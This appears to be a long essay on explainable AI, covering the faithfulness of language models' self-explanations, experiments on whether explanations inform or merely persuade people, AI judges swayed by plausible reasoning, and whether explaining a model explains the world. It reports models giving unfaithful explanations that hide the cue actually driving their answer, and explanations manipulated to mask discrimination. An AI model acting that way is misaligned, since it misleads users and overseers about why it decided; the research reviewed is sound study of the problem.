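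In one of their examples, a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" is plausible. When the options were (A) implausible and (B) plausible, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that Silva was a skilful player. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant implausible, and explained that goalkeepers and defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Each explanation reads well on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options.

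In one 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always came first. The models then chose wrong answers more often on new questions and changed their explanations to support those answers. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the model probably didn't depend on the trace to reach it.

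These tests can also show that a trace is informative. If a planted mistake in a calculation changes the answer, the answer depends on the calculation, and the trace tells readers something true about how the model reached it. Agarwal and colleagues note that writing out the steps noticeably improves models' results in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, which suggests that models often use the written steps to reach their answers. An informative trace can still be incomplete. It might include the arithmetic that led to an answer but omit the order of the options, which also influenced it.

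An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because a model may be able to answer an easy question without the trace, and the steps in the trace may still resemble what it would have computed anyway.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and gives three reasons to doubt their faithfulness. A language model has no separate access to the process that produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer that the model was supposed to explain. Models also tend to agree with their users and to invent things.

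They are equally critical of the tests of faithfulness. Many of these assume that a model gives the same output for the same input, but language models often don't, so a changed answer may be due to chance. The tests also assume that similar inputs should produce similar answers, yet removing a comma can change a language model's prediction. Other tests delete the words that an explanation identifies as important, which should change the prediction. A model may keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, because it draws on what it learned in training. In that case, the explanation was probably unfaithful. But a model may also refuse to answer because the deletions made the text look strange, and such a refusal is weak evidence about the explanation.

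Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend repeating each test, measuring separately how sensitive the model is to wording, and checking that altered texts don't introduce new clues. Several teams have measured the faithfulness of self-explanations, but researchers don't yet agree on which measures to trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, includes a framework for testing whether existing measures for reasoning traces are reliable. A percentage for how often a model's traces are faithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

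Some uses of self-explanations depend less on faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to her. She can check the evidence against the patient's records, however the model selected it. This wouldn't work for Anna, who wants to know what produced her refusal rather than whether there is a good argument for refusing someone like her.

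### When the explainer has something to gain

Most of these tests assume that the person producing the explanation wants it to be accurate. In the talk that Hullman describes, von Luxburg distinguished this cooperative situation from an adversarial one, in which the explainer's interests conflict with the reader's. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the best explanation she can get, but a lender may not, because applicants who know the real reason for a refusal could change only as much as they need to get accepted.

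The conflict matters because so many explanations are defensible. The bank can use LIME or SHAP, compare Anna with the average applicant or with someone who just qualified, and fill SHAP's empty slots in either of two ways. It can also retrain its network and get an equally accurate model with different explanations. With three methods, four baselines and five settings, it would have 60 possible letters. It could generate them all, send the one that suits it best, and truthfully say that it used an accepted method. Von Luxburg concluded that trying to guarantee good explanations in these conditions has little value, and that laws creating a right to an explanation fail to account for the problem.

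A model's owner can also manipulate explanations, not just choose among them. In research on insurance pricing, Huang, Hooker and a colleague made a model's explanations look neutral while its predictions remained discriminatory.

The bank would have less freedom if it had to commit to its method, baseline and settings before any applications arrived. Psychologists adopted a similar rule, called pre-registration, after many of their published findings turned out to be false positives. A regulator could also choose the method, or require the bank to answer specific questions by rerunning the model. To detect discrimination, Huang and Hooker recommend checking the model's outputs for different groups of real customers. An auditor with access to the bank's records could do this without relying on an explanation.

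## Whether explanations inform people or only persuade them

An explanation can describe a model correctly without making readers better at deciding when to follow the model. It can also help them despite misdescribing the model, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool. Researchers test how explanations affect people by showing some participants a model's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations, then comparing their decisions. The researchers' conclusions depend heavily on what they choose to measure.

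### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Suppose the bank's loan officer reviews 100 of the network's recommendations, 70 of them right and 30 wrong, without explanations. He then reviews a similar batch with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations he follows | 49 of 70 (70%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations he follows | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
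| Recommendations he follows in total | 61 | 87 |
| Correct decisions | 67 | 69 |

His reliance, which is how often he follows the network, has risen from 61 to 87. He would probably also say he trusts it more, and he makes two more correct decisions. But he now catches 6 of the network's 30 mistakes, down from 18. If the bank employs him to catch mistakes, the explanations have made him much worse at his job.

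Two things may have changed here, his general willingness to say yes and his discrimination, meaning his ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates them:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, so an explanation that informs people raises it. A lower c means that the person accepts answers more readily, which is the effect of an explanation that only persuades. The officer's d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.44 and his c falls from −0.14 to −1.06, so he has become less discriminating and far more willing to agree.

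Neither trust questionnaires nor counts of how often people follow the model can detect this difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. They reviewed 22 studies that recorded reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Explanations and other aids improved people's reliance in seven of the studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

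In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The groups judged 86, 83 and 81 per cent of the answers correctly, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the explanation group accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers, compared with 71.5 per cent for the group with the full article.

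People accepted roughly 26 per cent of the wrong answers with the article, 19 per cent with the paragraphs and 60 per cent with the explanation. These estimates come from the formula (A − C + 0.3) / 0.6, where A is the share of answers a group accepted and C is the share it judged correctly. The same averages show little change in d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It was about 2.0 with the article and 1.8 with the explanation. The criterion c, which is lower when people accept answers more readily, fell from about −0.35 to −1.2. So the explanations mainly made people readier to accept answers. The instructions may have contributed, because the researchers told participants that a second AI would check each answer but had actually prompted it to justify the answer.

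### How much an explanation could help

An explanation can't improve a decision that people already make as well as the evidence allows. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose that, before testing any explanation on people, researchers work out how much the decisions could improve. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way.

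Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, because always ordering one scores 0.40 on average and never ordering one scores 0.50. Now suppose a perfect reasoner could use the scans to split the patients into two equal groups, with the disease in 70 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. She would order biopsies only for the first group and score ½(0.70) + ½(0.50) = 0.60. Guo and colleagues define three measures from scores like these:

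- The *theoretic value* is the perfect reasoner's gain from having the patients' data, here 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that doctors don't already capture. If doctors with the scan and the model's prediction order biopsies for half the patients, and 60 per cent of those have the disease, they score 0.55. That leaves 0.05.
- The *behavioural value* is the change in real doctors' scores when they also get the explanation. If they reach 0.57, it is 0.02, or 40 per cent of what was available to them.

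The first measure doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who has the data and the prediction would gain nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from them. Anyone who expects explanations to help therefore assumes that people don't fully use the information they have. That assumption is safe, but how much people miss varies from task to task.

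They applied the measures to two older experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words with LIME improved their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for showing them similar reviews and 7 for highlighting words at random. The random highlights contained no information about the review or the model, so most of the benefit of the LIME highlights may not have depended on which words they marked. People may simply have followed a model that was better at the task than they were.

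In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. According to Guo and colleagues, most of those explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and Bansal and colleagues could have found this out by first testing a few people without explanations.

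### Three experiments with language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when readers can't check an answer for themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers, and the others also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

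The paper reports precision (p), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (r), the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is r(1 − p)/p. For the group that saw only answers, that share is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or 53 per cent.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
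|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

The abstract calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and says that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. The table doesn't support this. Reasoning traces led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and d′ was as high with traces as with two-sided arguments. The acceptance rates reported elsewhere in the paper show no rise in wrong answers accepted with traces (54.0 per cent against 54.2). One-sided arguments increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

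Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, which would matter to a hospital or a court. But each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 47 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if each person's answers are correlated. The main text reports no significance tests.

People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83 per cent of responses), although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They were least likely to say this about the traces (57 per cent). People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent).

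*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample of 320 people. Some predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and others predicted whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

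The researchers had predicted in advance that more persuasive language would make decisions less accurate, but it made no significant difference. No kind of explanation improved accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the model significantly more often. The increase was smaller with mild persuasion and smaller still with extreme persuasion, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. The model was usually right, so following it more often should have raised accuracy a little. An exploratory analysis suggests that it didn't because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

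The result most favorable to explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. Each group of 20 saw the answers either alone or with one kind of support.

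| Support | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Correcting a wrong answer was harder than rejecting it, because students also had to choose the right option. With the model's explanations, students did better both on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong, and they beat the model's own score of 60 per cent. Persuasion alone could explain only the first improvement. Students still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The paper prints identical test statistics for the effects on correction and on accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how reliable the correction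 result is.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. Among 100 students, the model's answer alone more than doubled accuracy, and no added explanation improved it significantly. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 38 per cent for those who saw probabilities, though the difference narrowly missed significance. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, the team showed the answer before the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after students saw the answer and was 49 per cent after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

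### Plausible arguments and AI judges

Arguments can also change people's minds about things they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Participants rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading GPT-4o's argument for it, against it or both. The arguments described circumstances that, if true, would make the answer more or less likely, but they gave no new facts.

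Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Arguments for a right answer *lowered* its rating, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people wonder why anyone would bother to argue for something obvious. Their averages also show how far apart people placed the right and wrong answers:

| Argument shown | Gap on social questions | Gap on general questions |
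|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap, including the two-sided kind that did well in the exam experiment. A reader who already knows the answer may gain little from hearing both sides. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants. The answers also differed only in how plausible they were, so someone who lowers a rating from "very likely" to "likely" hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

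Language models now also do much of the grading of other models' answers during training and testing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if a proposed answer to a question about a medical scan, chart or other image matched the image. On average, the models rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers given without an explanation, but only 28.6 per cent of those given with step-by-step reasoning. A plain justification had nearly the same effect, and so did arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense lists of facts. An argument's effectiveness did not correlate with how rhetorical it was.

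The models also rejected fewer right answers, with the rate falling from 23.3 to 11.7 per cent. These averages give a discrimination score (d′) of 0.54 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, while the measure of bias (c) falls from −0.46 to −0.88. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each model separately and found a clear shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that the judge was accepting many more wrong answers.

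Explanations with no specific content made the models slightly less willing to accept an answer, so the models were responding to support for the particular answer and not merely to extra text. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Telling judges to be cautious helped on average but made one model slightly worse, so a developer would have to test this instruction on its own judge.

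### Data scientists and simple models

Two older studies tested whether expertise or a simpler model would solve the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a technology company use either SHAP or an additive model with built-in charts. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants noticed a problem with it. One saw the spike, couldn't account for it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found two or three of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

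In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations no less reasonable and were about as willing to put the model into use. People shown the additive model's charts read them more accurately than people shown SHAP charts, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

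Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested that preference directly in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. Its predictions for the main set of apartments were identical in every version, so only the presentation could affect people's decisions.

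People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but no more inclined to follow them, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The model greatly overvalued the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed its cause.

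The researchers suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment. When they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The finding counts against the argument that anyone who could read the pneumonia model would have questioned its entry for asthma. But the participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes with the model, and Rudin could reply that interpretable models are also meant for people who have time to audit them.

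### Why the experiments disagree

Explanations had more room to help on some tasks than on others, as Guo and colleagues' measures would suggest. People needed help spotting fake hotel reviews but hardly any judging the tone of a beer review. Written explanations may also suit logic questions better than visual puzzles, because the reader doesn't have to turn words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues caution that their experiments differed in task, model and explanation quality, so they can't say which of these mattered.

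Another likely factor is whether the reader can check the reasoning. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, and an explanation that sets out the argument step by step can reveal where it goes wrong. A reader can't tell from a story about a pupil's study habits whether that pupil passed. The experiment on endangered animals fits this account. The group that saw only the explanation couldn't open the article, and its results were worst on answers that drew on several parts of the text. In the fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, people cared most about the underlying evidence and used explanations as a sign of where the system might be unreliable.

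Long reasoning traces are hard to check even when all the steps are visible. Participants in a study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and badly organised, and searched the web to find the mistakes.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only when people can use them to verify the answer. Guo and colleagues think this is too strong, because an explanation might instead show that a problem is beyond the model's ability and prompt people to use their own knowledge. The exam experiment gives some support for their view. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw the reasoning trace judged 59 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

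Expertise may also matter, but there is little evidence. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The LSAT participants were students of science and engineering, who may be better at following an argument than the online workers in most of the other experiments. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were somewhat harder to fool with the rearranged charts, though many experienced people still took the tools at face value.

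Several of the conflicting results could also be partly due to chance. Each LSAT group faced wrong answers only 80 times in total, so the rise in corrections from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent amounts to 38 corrections instead of 22. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a few hundred people. The 320-person study is more reliable on overall accuracy, but its finding about wrong predictions came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

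The bank could run a better test on its own staff by giving loan officers old applications with known outcomes and counting how many of the network's mistakes they catch with and without explanations. It would have to leave out the applicants it refused, because it never learned whether they would have repaid. The bank would also learn little about Anna's situation, since she receives an explanation after the decision and has no recommendation to accept or reject. All these experiments involve people who decide with a model's help, and none measures whether someone in her position can tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one.

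## Whether explaining an accurate model explains the world

The people in those experiments used explanations to judge a model's answers. Many scientists have the more ambitious aim of learning how a phenomenon works. They train an opaque model on data about brains, proteins or earthquakes, check that it predicts well, and then explain the model. Oh and Jin argue that explaining the model doesn't show how the phenomenon works, however accurate the model and faithful the explanation.

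Oh and Jin's argument starts from two checks. Researchers compare the model's predictions with what happened, to see whether the model is reliable, and they compare the explanation with the model, to see whether the explanation is faithful. A reliable model gives a scientist reason to believe its next prediction. But she wants to know about the structure of the phenomenon, by which they mean its causes, its mechanisms, and what would happen if something in it changed. Neither check uses any information about that structure. Two models can therefore do equally well on both checks even if only one works as the phenomenon does, and no way of combining the results of the checks can tell the models apart.

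### Three perfect models of a greenhouse

Suppose a grower gives each plant x₁ litres of water and x₂ scoops of fertiliser a week, and always gives as many scoops as litres. In her soil the fertiliser does nothing, and each litre of water adds 2 centimetres of growth. So in the world, growth is

y = 2x₁

In her records x₂ always equals x₁, so all three models in the table predict the growth of every plant perfectly. The attributions are for a plant that got one litre and one scoop, and the baseline is a plant that got neither.

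| Model | Predicted growth | Attribution to water | Attribution to fertiliser | Prediction for one litre and no fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 cm | 2 | 0 | 2 cm |
| 2x₂ | 2 cm | 0 | 2 | 0 cm |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 cm |

Each attribution describes its own model exactly. If the grower stopped buying fertiliser, her plants would grow just as well, but only the first attribution suggests this.

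Any model of the form ax₁ + (2 − a)x₂ also predicts the records perfectly, with attributions of a and 2 − a. With a = 5, these are 5 and −3, so fertiliser would seem to stunt the plants. More records from the same greenhouse wouldn't help us choose between these models, because all of them would predict the new records correctly.

Nothing in training favours the true model either. One common method favours models with a small sum of squared weights. That sum is 4 for 2x₁ and for 2x₂ but 2 for x₁ + x₂, so the method would select x₁ + x₂, which attributes half the growth to fertiliser. The grower could find out which model is true by giving one plant a litre of water and no fertiliser. It would grow 2 centimetres, which only 2x₁ predicts.

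Real data are rarely this extreme, but correlated inputs are common. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, found that age, sex, high blood pressure, pulse and fatty liver disease had the largest SHAP scores. According to the study, some of its inputs are correlated and may share information, so the scores don't establish that any one input has its own effect.

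### Why better scores don't close the gap

Oh and Jin respond to the idea that the problem would shrink as models and explanations improved. They present three cases, each with wider agreement between the model and the phenomenon than the one before.

Some chest X-ray models relied on text markers to detect Covid-19. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the marker that shows left and right between a positive and a negative image. This changed the models' output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the saliency maps that highlighted the marker were faithful. Testing at new hospitals exposed the mistake, because the models lost about half their performance there. But the maps had highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so researchers had to know what radiologists look for to see that only the lungs were relevant.

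Testing a model at more hospitals would not expose a misleading clue that is the same everywhere. Suppose every hospital positions its sick patients differently from its healthy ones. A model that detects posture will then make the same predictions as a model that detects disease, wherever they are tested. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but the tests include no such patient. Somebody has to create the case by altering an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either requires knowledge of patients and X-rays that isn't in the model or its explanation.

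In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. One greenhouse model might double the amount of water, and another might add the amount to itself. Both give the right output for every plant, but faithful accounts of their internal steps would describe two different processes, and a plant may use neither. A scientist whose model happened to match the plant's steps would have a true belief about the plant. But she would have had equally good evidence for a false belief if she had trained the other model, so Oh and Jin conclude that she was lucky and doesn't know how the plant works.

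This case is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover a natural mechanism by studying a network's internals with probes or sparse autoencoders. It is less serious for attributions, which would be 2 and 0 for both greenhouse models. If a model correctly predicted the result of every combination of water and fertiliser that the grower chose to try, its attributions would be right about the effects of water and fertiliser. That is a much harder test than researchers usually set, because it compares predictions with experimental results instead of observational records.

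Researchers can also build knowledge of causes into a model. A grower who knew that the fertiliser was useless could leave it out of her model, and a faithful explanation of the model would then be right about the greenhouse. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that she supplied the knowledge herself. She also specified only that growth depends on water, not how water produces it. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) argues that people mostly build machine-learning models without drawing on the theory of the field they are studying, so the models often lack this kind of knowledge.

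### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model has the same problem, although anyone can read it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the story to an American project of the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system, which produced readable if-then rules, learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

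The researchers were sure that the networks had learned this too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could change the weight.

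One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, all of whom had been in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on it and stated that anyone using them to send patients home would have to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This could be false for a condition such as asthma. The models' accuracy did not reveal this problem, since their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. It also did not show which inputs mattered, since the models used between 6 and 46 variables and one of them ignored age.

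Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with a few pairwise interactions on data from the same patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and reproduced the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original researchers hadn't noticed.

Each curve in this model shows exactly what the model computes, so the curves are faithful explanations of it. Caruana and colleagues still warn readers against interpreting the curves as causal effects, because adding or removing one input could change the curves for the rest. Rudin's remedy therefore doesn't close the gap that Oh and Jin describe, but it makes suspicious patterns easier to find, which is how the researchers caught this one.

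Finding the pattern didn't show what should replace it. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the effect of asthma or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, and choosing between these requires medical knowledge. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing models of this kind, deletes the effect and calls this the conservative choice, since asthmatics may well be at higher risk.

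Even the usual account of what went wrong is less certain than it sounds. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and that this care lowered their risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that this account came from the project's doctors, who thought it over when asked and said that most such patients "probably were immediately admitted to the hospital". Their informed opinion may well be right, but people with asthma may also have sought help sooner, and the model can't show how much each factor contributed to their lower risk.

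### Predictive features reported as causes

In 2018 Wang and Kosinski published a neural network that guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time, and a gay woman from a straight woman 83 per cent of the time. Wang and Kosinski argued that this supported a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences sexual orientation, because the theory predicts that gay people's faces will be less typical of their sex.

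Emily Sullivan criticises this step in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. As Wang and Kosinski themselves noted, many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and poses in dating profiles. These features can be excellent for prediction, but they have nothing to do with hormones before birth. The network would have been just as accurate if the theory were false.

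Medical papers that use SHAP often warn against reading its scores as evidence about causes. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, says that a high SHAP score for embryo quality isn't evidence that improving it would raise the chance of a live birth. But it also recommends using the scores to counsel individual patients, who may well take them as statements about causes. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which states that SHAP "does not infer causality". *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted attribution method in medicine and cancer research, and warns that its popularity isn't a sign that it finds causes. These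 warnings suggest that researchers expect the mistake, but they don't show how often anyone makes it.

Readers can also misunderstand why a feature predicts an outcome. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, describe a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital, and an explanation that correctly lists last year's healthcare costs as an important input. Some patients have low costs because they couldn't afford treatment, and the model will underestimate their risk. Readers who take low costs as a sign of good health will miss this unless they know who can afford care, and no explanation of the model's computation includes that information.

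### Sullivan's reply

Sullivan blames the problem with the face study not on the model's opacity but on what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. She argues that with such evidence, researchers can learn about the phenomenon from a model even if they don't know all the details of how it works.

Sullivan supports this by comparing the face network with two others. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so if the network picks out a new visual pattern, there is good reason to investigate it. The other, called Deep Patient, predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups,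 so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Since all three networks are equally opaque, she attributes the difference in what we can learn from them to evidence from outside the networks.

Her argument relies on a comparison with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows that a city could become divided simply because people have mild preferences about their neighbours. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point out that nobody knows what process a neural network contains, which makes it hard to say what the outside evidence should confirm. Schelling put the process into his model himself, so researchers know to check whether people really move because of such preferences.

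In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan suggests how post-hoc explanations could help researchers use a model to explain the world. A method such as SHAP first identifies the features that the network relied on. Researchers then translate the result into a cautious claim about the world, for example that a certain kind of pigmentation may indicate melanoma. She acknowledges that the first step may fail and that nobody may know the right translation for the second. The first step requires a faithful attribution, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP often did no better than guessing.

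Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. According to Jensen, the data already solidly support a good model's correlations, but researchers don't know the causal mechanism that produces them. This describes the pneumonia case well, since the link between asthma and survival was real and the doctors had to work out what caused it.

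Climate science offers a more favourable example for Sullivan. Knüsel and Baumberger studied a machine-learning model of past temperatures and argued that it can help explain global warming, because the warming in the model depends on including human influences. They trust this result because it fits known physics and agrees with a simple physical model of the energy entering and leaving the Earth. Buijsman and Durán reply that the machine-learning model shows at most that human activity matters, not why. They also doubt that anyone could have trusted it without the physical model, which already provided the explanation. They conclude that the debate has not yet produced a clear example of a causal explanation that came from a machine-learning model.

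Sullivan disagrees with Oh and Jin less than it might seem, since all three require evidence from outside the model. Sullivan focuses more on what a model can explain once researchers have that evidence, while Oh and Jin warn scientists who don't have it.

### From how it might work to how it does

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a way something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it really happens. Schelling's model gave only a how-possibly explanation of segregation. Later surveys and other evidence about real neighbourhoods gave limited support to the claim that people's preferences actually contribute to it.

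According to Oh and Jin, explaining a model can at most suggest a how-possibly explanation, and they still want the suggestion to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or be testable. This condition is easy to meet, because almost any claim that an attribution suggests about a greenhouse is testable.

The additive model of pneumonia led to several hypotheses of this kind. Its predicted risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump came from retirement, which can change people's health insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. Retraining the model on other patients could show whether the second jump was an accident. If it reappeared, researchers would still need evidence about treatment to find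 its cause.

The predicted risk also fell after age 100. That could be because there were so few patients of that age, or because people who live so long are unusually healthy. According to *Interpretability, Then What?*, doctors feared that acting on this pattern without strong evidence would deprive very old people of care they needed.

The usefulness of such hypotheses depends partly on how hard they are to test. The grower needs only one plant, but a hospital may need a trial that takes years. It also depends on how much harm a false hypothesis could do. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that researchers need stronger outside evidence for a model when being wrong would be more harmful.

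The asthma case shows how the evidence has to change as the claim becomes stronger:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma | Reading the model, or changing the asthma entry and running it again |
| Hospital patients with asthma died less often than similar patients without it | Hospital records, preferably including new patients |
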